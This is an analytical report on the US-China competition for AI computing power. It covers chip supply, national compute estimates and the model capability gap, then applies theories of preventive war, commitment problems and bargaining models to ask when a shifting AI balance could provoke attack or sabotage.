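# Escalation and miscalculation in the US-China race for AI computing power

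## The contest over AI computing power between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete for the chips and data centers that train and run it. The processing power of this equipment is called compute. More compute has so far meant more capable AI, and some analysts argue that a large enough lead could become permanent. A government that expects its rival to gain such a lead may prefer to act early, through sabotage, coercion or force, and it may be wrong about how close the rival is.

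### What compute is and where it comes from

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers many times until the model's output fits an enormous body of text and other examples. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so a developer with more chips can train a larger model on more examples. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Developers keep using chips after training, to serve the model to users and to run experiments that lead to better methods, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

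According to CNAS, better software halves the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability every eight months. Reaching a new level still takes far more compute than reaching the last one, so AI supercomputers have grown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found that their performance doubled every nine months while their cost and power demand doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, the Colossus data center of the American company xAI, held 200,000 AI chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and required 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households.

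An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, which does the calculation, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to the university institute Stanford HAI (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American data centers. It prints the logic dies and joins them to the memory, much of which comes from South Korea. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips, SMIC prints them and CXMT makes memory. American export controls (government limits on sales to another country) keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, therefore expects Nvidia's chips to carry about twice as many transistors in the same area as Huawei's through 2030.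 It names HBM as the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026.

### How much compute each country has

Outside analysts have to estimate each country's stock of AI chips from indirect evidence. They usually state it in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. For *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data, Epoch AI tracked chips through customs records and added China's own production. It estimated Huawei's output from how much memory Huawei could get from each of its sources, how many chips that memory would supply, and how powerful each type of chip is.

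Other counts are broader. The Financial Times and the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, in *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), reported figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the power capacity of all data centers, whether or not they run AI. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, added up AI spending. Li's *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports national shares of total computing capacity that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave at a conference.

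| Measure | United States | China | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Output of the leading chip designer in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Data-center power, all uses | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | October 2026 | SemiAnalysis, in Világgazdaság |
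| AI-related spending in 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | November 2026 | China Finance 40 Forum team, in The Korea Times |
| Share of computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% | September 2026 | Wu, in Li |

The United States thus leads China by about two to one in general computing and about twenty-six to one in the output of the leading chip designer. The number of AI chips weighted by performance is the most informative measure for the race to build the most capable models, because China's chips are weaker on average. China received 18% of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. In the same data, the American share of new AI compute rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

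Recent chip deliveries account for much more of a country's AI computing power than older ones. Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship more than that in 2026 alone. A country's standing can therefore change within two or three years. On present trends, it is changing in America's favor. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

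China's total is the least certain number in the comparison because sellers and buyers hide the routes by which much of its supply arrives. Epoch AI estimated, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 to such rentals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That forecast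 included 2.8 million H100-equivalents of foreign cloud capacity by the end of 2027. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may reduce that capacity if the Commerce Department enforces it.

Electricity is where China has the upper hand. It generated 2.4 times as much as the United States in 2025, as The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports, and Világgazdaság gives a further 50 gigawatts or so of Chinese data-center capacity under construction or announced in October 2026. New Chinese sites typically take 12 to 18 months to build, against 18 to 24 in the United States. (The American 56 gigawatts may also flatter the present position, because ChinaTalk gives the same number as the capacity expected by the end of 2026.)

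But power is useful for AI only if there are chips to use it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but does not make up for the advanced chips and memory it lacks. The Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, supports her argument. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. That computing capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data center.

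### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than one would expect from the chip figures. Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. In data through about December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

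Estimates from the autumn of 2026 are close to that average, with some sign that the gap is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, cites an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. The best public American model then scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese one scored 47, although the firm had recently changed its method in a way that left Chinese models somewhat further behind. In December 2026, Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that GLM's developer might have to delay its next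 flagship model until 2027.

All of these comparisons use the date a company releases a model to the public. The true gap is probably wider, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for this, based on the author's guess.

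### Why a large compute gap leaves a gap of only months

Each step up in AI capability takes a multiple of the compute that the previous step took, so a large advantage in chips produces only a modest lead in time. IFP, whose work ChinaTalk summarizes, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, including rentals, and that this would give them a lead of about 13 months if past trends hold. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months, and a country that lost half its compute would fall back by only that much.

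Thirteen months is still about twice the lead that Epoch AI observes. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which CNAS (2026) describes as prompting another company's model for outputs and training one's own model on them. IFP estimates that distillation saves Chinese labs about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the observed one. The evidence for this estimate is scarce, and much of it comes from experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by following close behind another. A follower can also buy last year's training data at a discount, adopt methods that the leader has already paid to test, or steal secrets. Anthropic estimates a larger effect. In the Stanford FSI interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, the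 company's representative Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said that it might be close to 18 without distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it wants the government to act against companies that copy its models.

National totals can also mislead because no single developer controls a nation's chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier labs. *Why America Wins*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute in one national project to catch up. Beijing could therefore strengthen its best lab without adding any chips. This does not explain why the gap is small today. If anything, the Chinese labs are worse off than their country, since they have a sixteenth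 of their rivals' compute while China as a whole has roughly a seventh of America's. The main point of *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is that a country needs enough chips in one place to train one leading model, and can have them even if it is far behind in total.

### The claim that a lead could become permanent

A steady lead of seven months would give neither government much reason for alarm. The alarm comes from the idea that the race has a point after which the leader can no longer be caught. Writers usually place that point at one of two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. (Some recent American news writing uses "superintelligence" for AI of any kind. Lin applies it to the companies behind today's chatbots.)

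A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from getting a technology first and that latecomers cannot easily recover. A decisive strategic advantage is a much greater lead, large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Against a nuclear-armed rival, such a lead would have to overcome the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A country could dominate the AI industry for decades and still be unable to dictate terms to a rival whose missiles would survive an attack.

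Those who expect a permanent lead argue that AI can speed up its own development. AI research is largely software work, so a model that writes good code can help build its successor. The country with the better model and more chips to run it would then improve faster, and the gap would grow. CNAS expects compute to produce a "self-reinforcing cycle" of this kind. Anthropic has written that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they act now on export controls and distillation. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a "narrow window to pull ahead". According to CSIS, strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI would found a "hundred-year dynasty".

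Other evidence supports a lasting American lead better than a growing one. So far, the leader's discoveries have leaked to the follower quickly enough to hold the gap to months: DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. But copying offers China little hope of overtaking the United States. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly made this point to his AI staff when he banned them from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The pattern may also not continue if American companies manage to stop the copying. Anthropic says that its early defenses cut the data taken by distillers by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

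Analysts also disagree about whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about AGI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise treats the rivalry as a test of whole economies and systems of government. On that view, a few months' lead in the best model matters little, though it would matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself quickly. Nobody has established how long a lead would then have to be. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, none of them had a clear answer.

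## Windows of opportunity, preventive attack and preemptive attack

If a lead in AI could become permanent, the government falling behind would have a reason to act while it still could. Political scientists call such a period a window, and they disagree about how often states use one to attack.

### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state is stronger relative to its rival than it expects to be later. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is weaker relative to its rival than it expects to be later, or than it was before. Because power is relative, one side's window of opportunity is usually the other's window of vulnerability. A state that is behind can still have a window of opportunity if it expects to fall further behind. Suppose that Chinese leaders expect the American lead in compute to double within two years. China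 then has a window of opportunity, and the United States, although ahead, is in a window of vulnerability until its new chips arrive.

The two governments may also judge the trend differently. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives the example of 1870, when Prussia's army chief wanted war before French military reforms took effect and France's war minister wanted it before Prussia improved its rifles. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy suggests that such cases arise when at least one side misjudges the trend or when the two sides measure power differently. The United States and China could measure their positions in AI differently, since the United States has a growing lead in chips while China generates far more electricity.

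Windows also differ in length. Van Evera distinguishes slow trends, such as economic growth or an arms buildup, from sudden changes, such as the mobilization of an army. In AI, trends in chip production might open a long window, while a single large training run might open a short one.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state launches a preemptive attack because it believes a rival is about to strike. A preventive attack comes when no strike is imminent and aims to stop the rival from growing stronger. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Israel feared what Iraq might do once it had nuclear weapons.

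Preventive and preemptive attacks have different motives. Levy argues in a later essay, *Preventive War*, that leaders of a declining state want war now because they fear losing bargaining power, facing growing demands and perhaps having to fight later on worse terms. Leaders who preempt would rather avoid war, but they think one is coming and want the advantage of striking first. Proof that the rival had no plans to attack would therefore remove the reason for a preemptive attack but not for a preventive one.

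Van Evera adds that the advantage of striking first tempts both sides to attack, while a shift in power tempts only the declining side. Levy disagrees on both points, arguing that a strong state may prefer to let its enemy strike first, as Israel did in 1973, and that France and Prussia may both have had preventive motives in 1870.

### Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967

Levy classifies Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 as preemptive, and there is good evidence for this. Egypt sent troops into the Sinai desert on May 14, and Israeli officials came to fear an imminent attack. Defense Minister Moshe Dayan told the prime minister that it would be fatal to let Egypt strike first. He expected an Israeli first strike to destroy at least a hundred Egyptian warplanes. Israel attacked on June 5. By Van Evera's count, Egypt lost 254 of its 385 combat aircraft that day, and Israel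 lost 19 of its 197.

But Israel also had a preventive motive, a reason to attack early even if Egypt had no plan to attack. Arab armies were gathering on its borders and would in time have doubled the Arab forces there. Israeli officers estimated that each day of delay would add another 200 casualties if war came.

The timing also fits poorly with a purely preemptive explanation. Israel feared an Egyptian strike, yet it waited three weeks and spent the last week seeking American approval. The political scientist Alexander George concluded that the war resembles a preemptive war without meeting the strict definition. Van Evera thinks it does meet the definition and that Israel had both motives. He also thinks Egypt and Israel would probably have fought even if striking first had offered neither side an advantage.

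Levy's article helps explain why the case is hard to classify. When a hostile coalition is forming, each new member worsens the future balance and makes an attack more likely, so the preventive and preemptive motives grow together. In his later essay, Levy argues against labeling a whole war preventive, because most wars have several causes. He prefers to treat the preventive motive as one of those causes, and writes that he can think of no war for which it alone would have been sufficient.

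### How windows lead to war

Van Evera argues that windows can lead to haste as well as preventive attack. A declining state wants to settle disputes while it can still bargain from strength, so it may break off talks that need more time. In 1755, Britain and France were close to an agreement over the Ohio Valley. Their dispute came largely from false intelligence, and French leaders were just discovering this when both countries rushed to take military steps before the balance changed.

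A declining state also takes more risks, because peace looks less attractive if its position is going to get worse. Some of its leaders may welcome a crisis as a test of the rival's intentions. They reason that a rival willing to fight now would also have fought later, so it is better to fight now, before their own state weakens further.

The rising state has the opposite problem: it wants to avoid a war until it is stronger. It may therefore hide its grievances and ambitions, as Nazi Germany did in the early 1930s, and its rivals then have less chance to settle the dispute or to deter it. An open offer of peace may not help either, since the declining state has to ask whether the rising one will keep its word later. Palestinian Arab leaders rejected a settlement with the Zionists in the 1930s partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once they were stronger. (The next section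 gives the formal version of this problem.)

All of these effects depend on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thinks time is against it will hurry just as much as one that is right. Van Evera argues that large windows are rare but that governments often imagine them or exaggerate their size. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably came from real or imagined windows.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is gaining. They also note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders would have no reason to attack early, even if their rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

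### How often states act on a window

Van Evera lists only wars, so his list cannot show how often leaders saw a window and did nothing. Two other scholars give quite different accounts.

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant state fears a deep decline but is still strong enough to win. Levy, who draws partly on Copeland, thinks a shift in power is more dangerous when two states are far stronger than the rest, because the declining state then has fewer useful allies and less reason to fear that a third power will exploit its losses.

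Richard Ned Lebow found in a 1984 article that states often let windows of opportunity pass. Levy objects that Lebow mostly studied states that had a military advantage, rather than states that expected to lose one. If so, Lebow's cases show that strength alone does not tempt states to attack, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of fearing decline. Still, Levy's own examples support Lebow to some extent. Britain did not attack the rising United States in the late nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

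The type of government may matter too. Randall Schweller claims in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this too strong, though he finds it plausible that voters and elections make such wars less likely.

Levy's essay also says that a preventive attack is more likely when the power shift is large, fast and permanent, or when it takes the rival across an important military threshold. An attack is also more likely when the declining state expects the rival to exploit its new strength, cannot protect itself in other ways, such as by finding allies or building more weapons, and expects to win now with acceptable losses.

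The AI race meets some of these conditions better than others. If AI began to speed up its own development, the resulting shift in power could be large, fast and permanent. But neither the United States nor China could expect to defeat a nuclear-armed rival without heavy losses. On present trends, China is losing ground in compute and is also the weaker country. Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars, though he treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception. Copeland's theory would be more worrying if the United States came to expect China to overtake it.

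### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

War can also come from fear when neither side is declining. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could become trapped by their expectations of each other. His subject was a "multiplier" effect, in which a small chance of attack grows as each side takes the other's fear into account. The danger arises when both sides prefer peace but each would much rather strike first than be struck first. The reasoning goes like this:

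1. Country A sees a small chance that country B will attack it for reasons of its own.
2. B knows that A is afraid and that A could protect itself by striking first. B now has to fear an attack by A, even if A wants nothing from it.
3. A realizes that B has this fear and might strike first for protection. A therefore thinks an attack by B is more likely than it did before.
4. B goes through the same steps about A. The two estimates keep rising until they level off or until one country decides that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

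Mutual fear can lead to war or level off, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of harm if it were struck first and 20 if it struck first. It is better off attacking if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20%. Both countries start at 10%, so neither attacks. If each round of reasoning adds 60% as much fear as the round before, the estimate rises from 10% to 16%, then to 19.6% and 21.8%, and both countries now have a reason to attack. If each round adds only 30% as much, the estimate levels off at about 14% and there is no war.

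The outcome also depends on how much a country loses by waiting. If enough of its forces could survive a surprise attack to reduce the loss from being struck first to 40, it would attack only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 50%. Even with the faster growth, fear would level off at 25%. This is why strategists of Schelling's school wanted the United States to protect its bombers from surprise attack. They also wanted it to give up weapons that could disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, because these gave Soviet leaders a reason to shoot first.

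Van Evera finds the logic compelling, but when he searched history for wars that began this way, he found only one weak instance. He writes that leaders often expect a rival to attack suddenly but rarely think it might do so because it fears them.

Van Evera thinks that an advantage in striking first does more harm by encouraging secrecy. Before attacking Egypt in 1967, Israel sent soldiers on leave, and Dayan told the press that diplomacy deserved a chance. Egyptian air force officers thought an Israeli first strike could destroy at most 20% of their planes, and Egypt expected other powers to reverse any defeat. The attack came before anyone could correct these mistakes. Van Evera suggests that Egypt's president, Nasser, might have backed down if he had had more time.

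### Three hypothetical acts in the AI race

Blocking chip sales to slow a rival has a preventive motive, because the aim is to keep the rival from growing stronger. But it is not an attack, and Levy reserves the term preventive war for military force. If the policy works, it may make the country that blocks the sales less anxious about the future and so less likely to use force. It has the opposite effect on the rival. A government that expects to have too few chips to keep up next year has a window of opportunity now, and a reason to act before the shortage begins.

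**Sabotaging a rival's training run before it finishes** is a preventive attack, provided that the rival is not about to strike. The saboteur is trying to stop a new capability, not an imminent attack, though the deadline may make the sabotage feel preemptive. It would come closer to preemption if the saboteur had good evidence that the rival planned to use the model against it as soon as training finished. Levy notes that a limited strike on a rival's weapons program is worth less if the rival can soon rebuild. Likewise, if the rival could restart the run within weeks, the saboteur would have risked a war for a short delay.

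**Striking because the rival's sabotage seems imminent** is a preemptive attack, but it makes sense only if it stops the sabotage. Striking the hackers or the computers they work from might stop it, but destroying the rival's data centers might not, and would give the rival a much stronger reason to go ahead.

A preventive motive on one side can therefore create a preemptive motive on the other. If Washington had reason to sabotage a Chinese training run, Beijing might guess this and strike first, even if it had no other reason to attack. Similarly, according to Van Evera, Russia mobilized early in 1914 partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering a preventive war.

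## Why a coming shift in power can make attack look rational

A state that expects to decline has a reason to fight before it weakens, but its rising rival has an equally good reason to offer concessions to avoid a war. War would damage both, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could win by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that preventive war can still occur because both sides know the rising state will be free to break the settlement once it is stronger.

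### The puzzle of costly war

Suppose that countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each country 10. A would expect to gain 50 by fighting, and B 30. Together they would get 20 less than the territory is worth, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the acceptable divisions would move up to between 80 and 100, but the range would still be 20 wide, because its width equals the combined cost of the war and doesn't depend on the balance of power.

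Fearon argues that several familiar explanations of war fail because they ignore the room for a deal that both sides would prefer to war. The lack of a world government means that nothing stops states from fighting, but it does not explain why they would choose a destructive war over a less harmful deal. A leader's belief that the gains from war will exceed the losses does not explain it either, since a deal could bring the same gains without the losses. Fearon objects to the usual account of preventive war on similar grounds, because a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and so should offer concessions.

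He finds two explanations that hold up well. One is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not easily correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

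The other explanation is the commitment problem. (Fearon allowed for a third, a prize that nobody can divide. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with odds that match their chances in a war. The difficulty is that the loser might refuse to hand it over, which is again a commitment problem.)

### The commitment problem

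A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose state A will be much stronger next year. It offers state B a generous, permanent share of a disputed territory if B does not attack now, and both would prefer this deal to war. But no court can hold A to its word. Next year A can demand more, and B, by then the weaker side, will give in rather than fight. B can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

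In Fearon's account, a declining state can have reason to attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over Americans.

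Attack can look rational to B even if B judges A correctly and does not think A's leaders wicked. In Fearon's model, both states agree on the balance of power and understand each other's aims perfectly. Friendlier leaders or better intelligence would therefore not remove the problem, and better intelligence can bring war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, then prepared to fight as it became more confident that he wanted more than it would ever give.

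The declining state, B, also has a commitment problem. If B could commit itself to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A could not use its new strength to demand more, and B would have no need to attack now. But A knows that B will probably back down next year.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to advanced AI and give two reasons why an American promise of restraint would be especially hard to believe. The gains from breaking the promise might be so large that no ordinary penalty, such as a damaged reputation, could outweigh them. American intentions might also change, because new leaders took office or because the same leaders wanted more once overwhelming power was within reach. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, but they think a rival's belief in such an advantage could be enough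 to raise the risk of an attack.

### Why large and rapid shifts are the dangerous ones

Fearon's logic does not imply that every rising state will be attacked. Powell worked out more generally when bargaining fails. In his account, two sides divide a stream of benefits over time, and either can use force to secure a share, though doing so destroys some of the benefits. To keep the peace, the side that is weaker for now has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by force. It can hand over everything it has today, but it can credibly promise only those future benefits that it will not be able to take back by force once it is stronger. If today's benefits and the credible promises together are not enough, the rival attacks.

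Powell shows that this happens when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total both sides save by not fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. A state that rises slowly can make many concessions along the way, each before it is strong enough to refuse, while a state that rises suddenly has time to make only one.

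The same mechanism can produce a preemptive attack. A state that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts the balance against itself. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every bargain, though he thinks it leaves less room for agreement.

The mechanism also applies when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Compute is also a source of power, because a concession over chips today would change each side's strength in the next negotiation.

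Powell explains that a series of such concessions need not lead to war if each one moves the balance only a little. The danger is a concession that moves it sharply, as losing a key mountain pass might. If nobody can catch the leader after AI reaches a certain level, the chips needed to reach that level would be like the mountain pass. If there is no such level, the two governments have much more room to bargain over chips.

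### When attack pays

Fearon's model of preventive war is simple enough to work through. A prize is worth 1 in every period. In each period, the rising state demands a share of it, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The model has four quantities:

- p1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war in the first period, before the shift.
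- p2 is its chance of winning in the second period and all later ones.
- d is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. With d = 0.9, a prize next period is worth 90% as much as the same prize now, and the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1−d), or 10.
- c is the declining state's cost of war, in units of one period's prize.

The condition for an attack follows in four steps:

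1. If the declining state attacks in the first period, it can expect (1−p1)/(1−d) − c.
2. If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it can from the second period on without causing a war. It will leave the declining state exactly what that state could get by fighting then, which is (1−p2)/(1−d) − c.
3. The most that the rising state can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + d[(1−p2)/(1−d) − c] to the declining state.
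4. The declining state attacks if the amount in step 1 is larger than the amount in step 3. Multiplying both by (1−d) and collecting terms gives **d·p2 − p1 > c(1−d)²**.

The left side grows with the size of the shift, and the right side grows with the cost of war. The formula holds while c is below (1−p2)/(1−d). Above that, the declining state would lose more than it gained by fighting in the second period, so the rising state can demand the whole prize, but no more. Peace is then worth 1 to the declining state, which attacks only if (1−p1)/(1−d) − c is greater than 1.

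### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real balance of power. Let d = 0.9, p1 = 0.4 and the prize be worth 10, so the declining state starts with a 60% chance of winning it.

If the rising state's chance of winning then jumps to 0.8, the left side of the condition is 0.32. The condition holds for every cost up to 2, the highest the formula covers. At higher costs, attacking is worth 6 − c and peace is worth 1, so the declining state gains by attacking at any cost below 5, or half the value of the entire future prize.

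A one-time shift to 0.45 is far less dangerous. The left side is only 0.005, and attack is worthwhile only if the losses from war are below 0.5. If the rising state's chance climbed from 0.4 to 0.8 in ten equal steps, attack would never be worthwhile, even if war caused no losses. At each step, the rising state could offset its coming strength by giving its rival a larger share in the meantime.

If the cost of war is above 5, no shift in power makes attack rational, because the declining state can enjoy the prize for one period and at worst gets nothing afterward. Nuclear retaliation deters a preventive attack in this way, by raising the cost of war far above anything the attacker could gain. The limit is lower for a state that is already behind. If the rising state starts with a 60% chance of winning instead of 40%, its rival attacks only if the cost of war is below 3. This would apply to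 China if the United States, already ahead in compute, extended its lead. The lower limit also fits Levy's observation that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

But the argument for deterrence assumes that getting nothing is the worst that peace can bring. Suppose instead that the declining state expects an extra loss, L, at the start of the second period, such as the destruction of its regime. Suppose also that it could prevent this loss by attacking now but not by fighting later. The loss counts for 0.9L today, so peace is worth 1 − 0.9L, and attack pays at any cost below 5 + 0.9L. With L = 20, the threshold rises to 23. A war that costs 10, which the declining state would otherwise never start, is now worth starting. (If losing the war would also destroy the regime, that risk has to be added to c, and the case for attacking is weaker.)

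| Change in the rising state's chance of winning | Attack pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.45 at once | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 in ten equal steps | never pays |
| 0.4 to 0.8 at once | 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 at once, with an extra loss of 20 | 23 |

In the AI race, what a government expects to lose from a shift in power matters more than the shift itself. If it expects its rival to win most of the world's AI business, or even to gain a stronger army, it faces a worse bargain later, but nuclear weapons should be enough to deter it from attacking. They may not deter it in the same way if it expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage and use that advantage to overthrow it.

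The exact thresholds depend on how one counts the losses from war. Powell points out that in a related model by Fearon, war causes a fixed loss, which becomes trivial next to the prize when states care a great deal about the future. If war instead destroys a fraction of the prize, even very patient states fight only over large shifts. In Powell's version, a shift of 40 percentage points leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 29% of the prize, and a shift of 5 points only if it would destroy less than about 5%. His version also lets the declining state make the offers, so that state keeps more of the gains from peace and has less reason to attack.

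### Doubt about whether the shift is coming

The argument so far assumes that both states know exactly when power will shift and by how much. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop this assumption. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from ordinary economic growth, so a rival can try to deter the investment. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter it, and there is peace. But a state whose investment the rival cannot see may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

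Outside analysts can estimate from satellite images how many chips a large data center holds, but not what the chips are doing or how capable any unreleased models are. A rival could therefore count the chips correctly and still miss a shift in power, or believe in one that was not happening.

Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome also requires a believable threat of war. If the declining state's losses from fighting would exceed 5 in the example, and it does not fear for its survival, it will not attack, and the rising state can build openly. Nuclear weapons make preventive war less likely, but they also remove one reason for a rising state to hold back.

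Doubt can also lower the pressure to attack. Patell and Guest list three claims that a rival might doubt: that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If war does 10 units of damage and the extra loss is 20, the declining state gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of the extra loss is above about 28%. If it gives each of the three claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of the extra loss is 12.5%, so it does better to wait. It would have even less reason to attack if it expected to catch up later.

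### Slowing the shift

Fearon notes that a rising state that fears an attack may also have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to its rival. The great powers of Europe did something similar when a state that had gained territory let others make matching gains. In the worked example, if war costs 1, the rising state avoids an attack by holding its chance of winning to about 0.455 instead of letting it jump to 0.8.

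Such a limit has to be reliable. A promise to train smaller AI models would have the same commitment problem as any other promise, because the state could break it in secret or once it was strong enough. Handing over chips would be harder to reverse, but it would also strengthen the rival in any later dispute.

### Sabotage as an alternative to war

The declining state in Fearon's model can only accept or fight, but real states have many options in between, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for a rival's enemies. In *Hassling*, the political scientist Peter Schram (2021) argues that low-level military operations short of war, which he calls hassling, can avert a preventive war. A state that can slow its rival's rise this way has less need to stop it by going to war.

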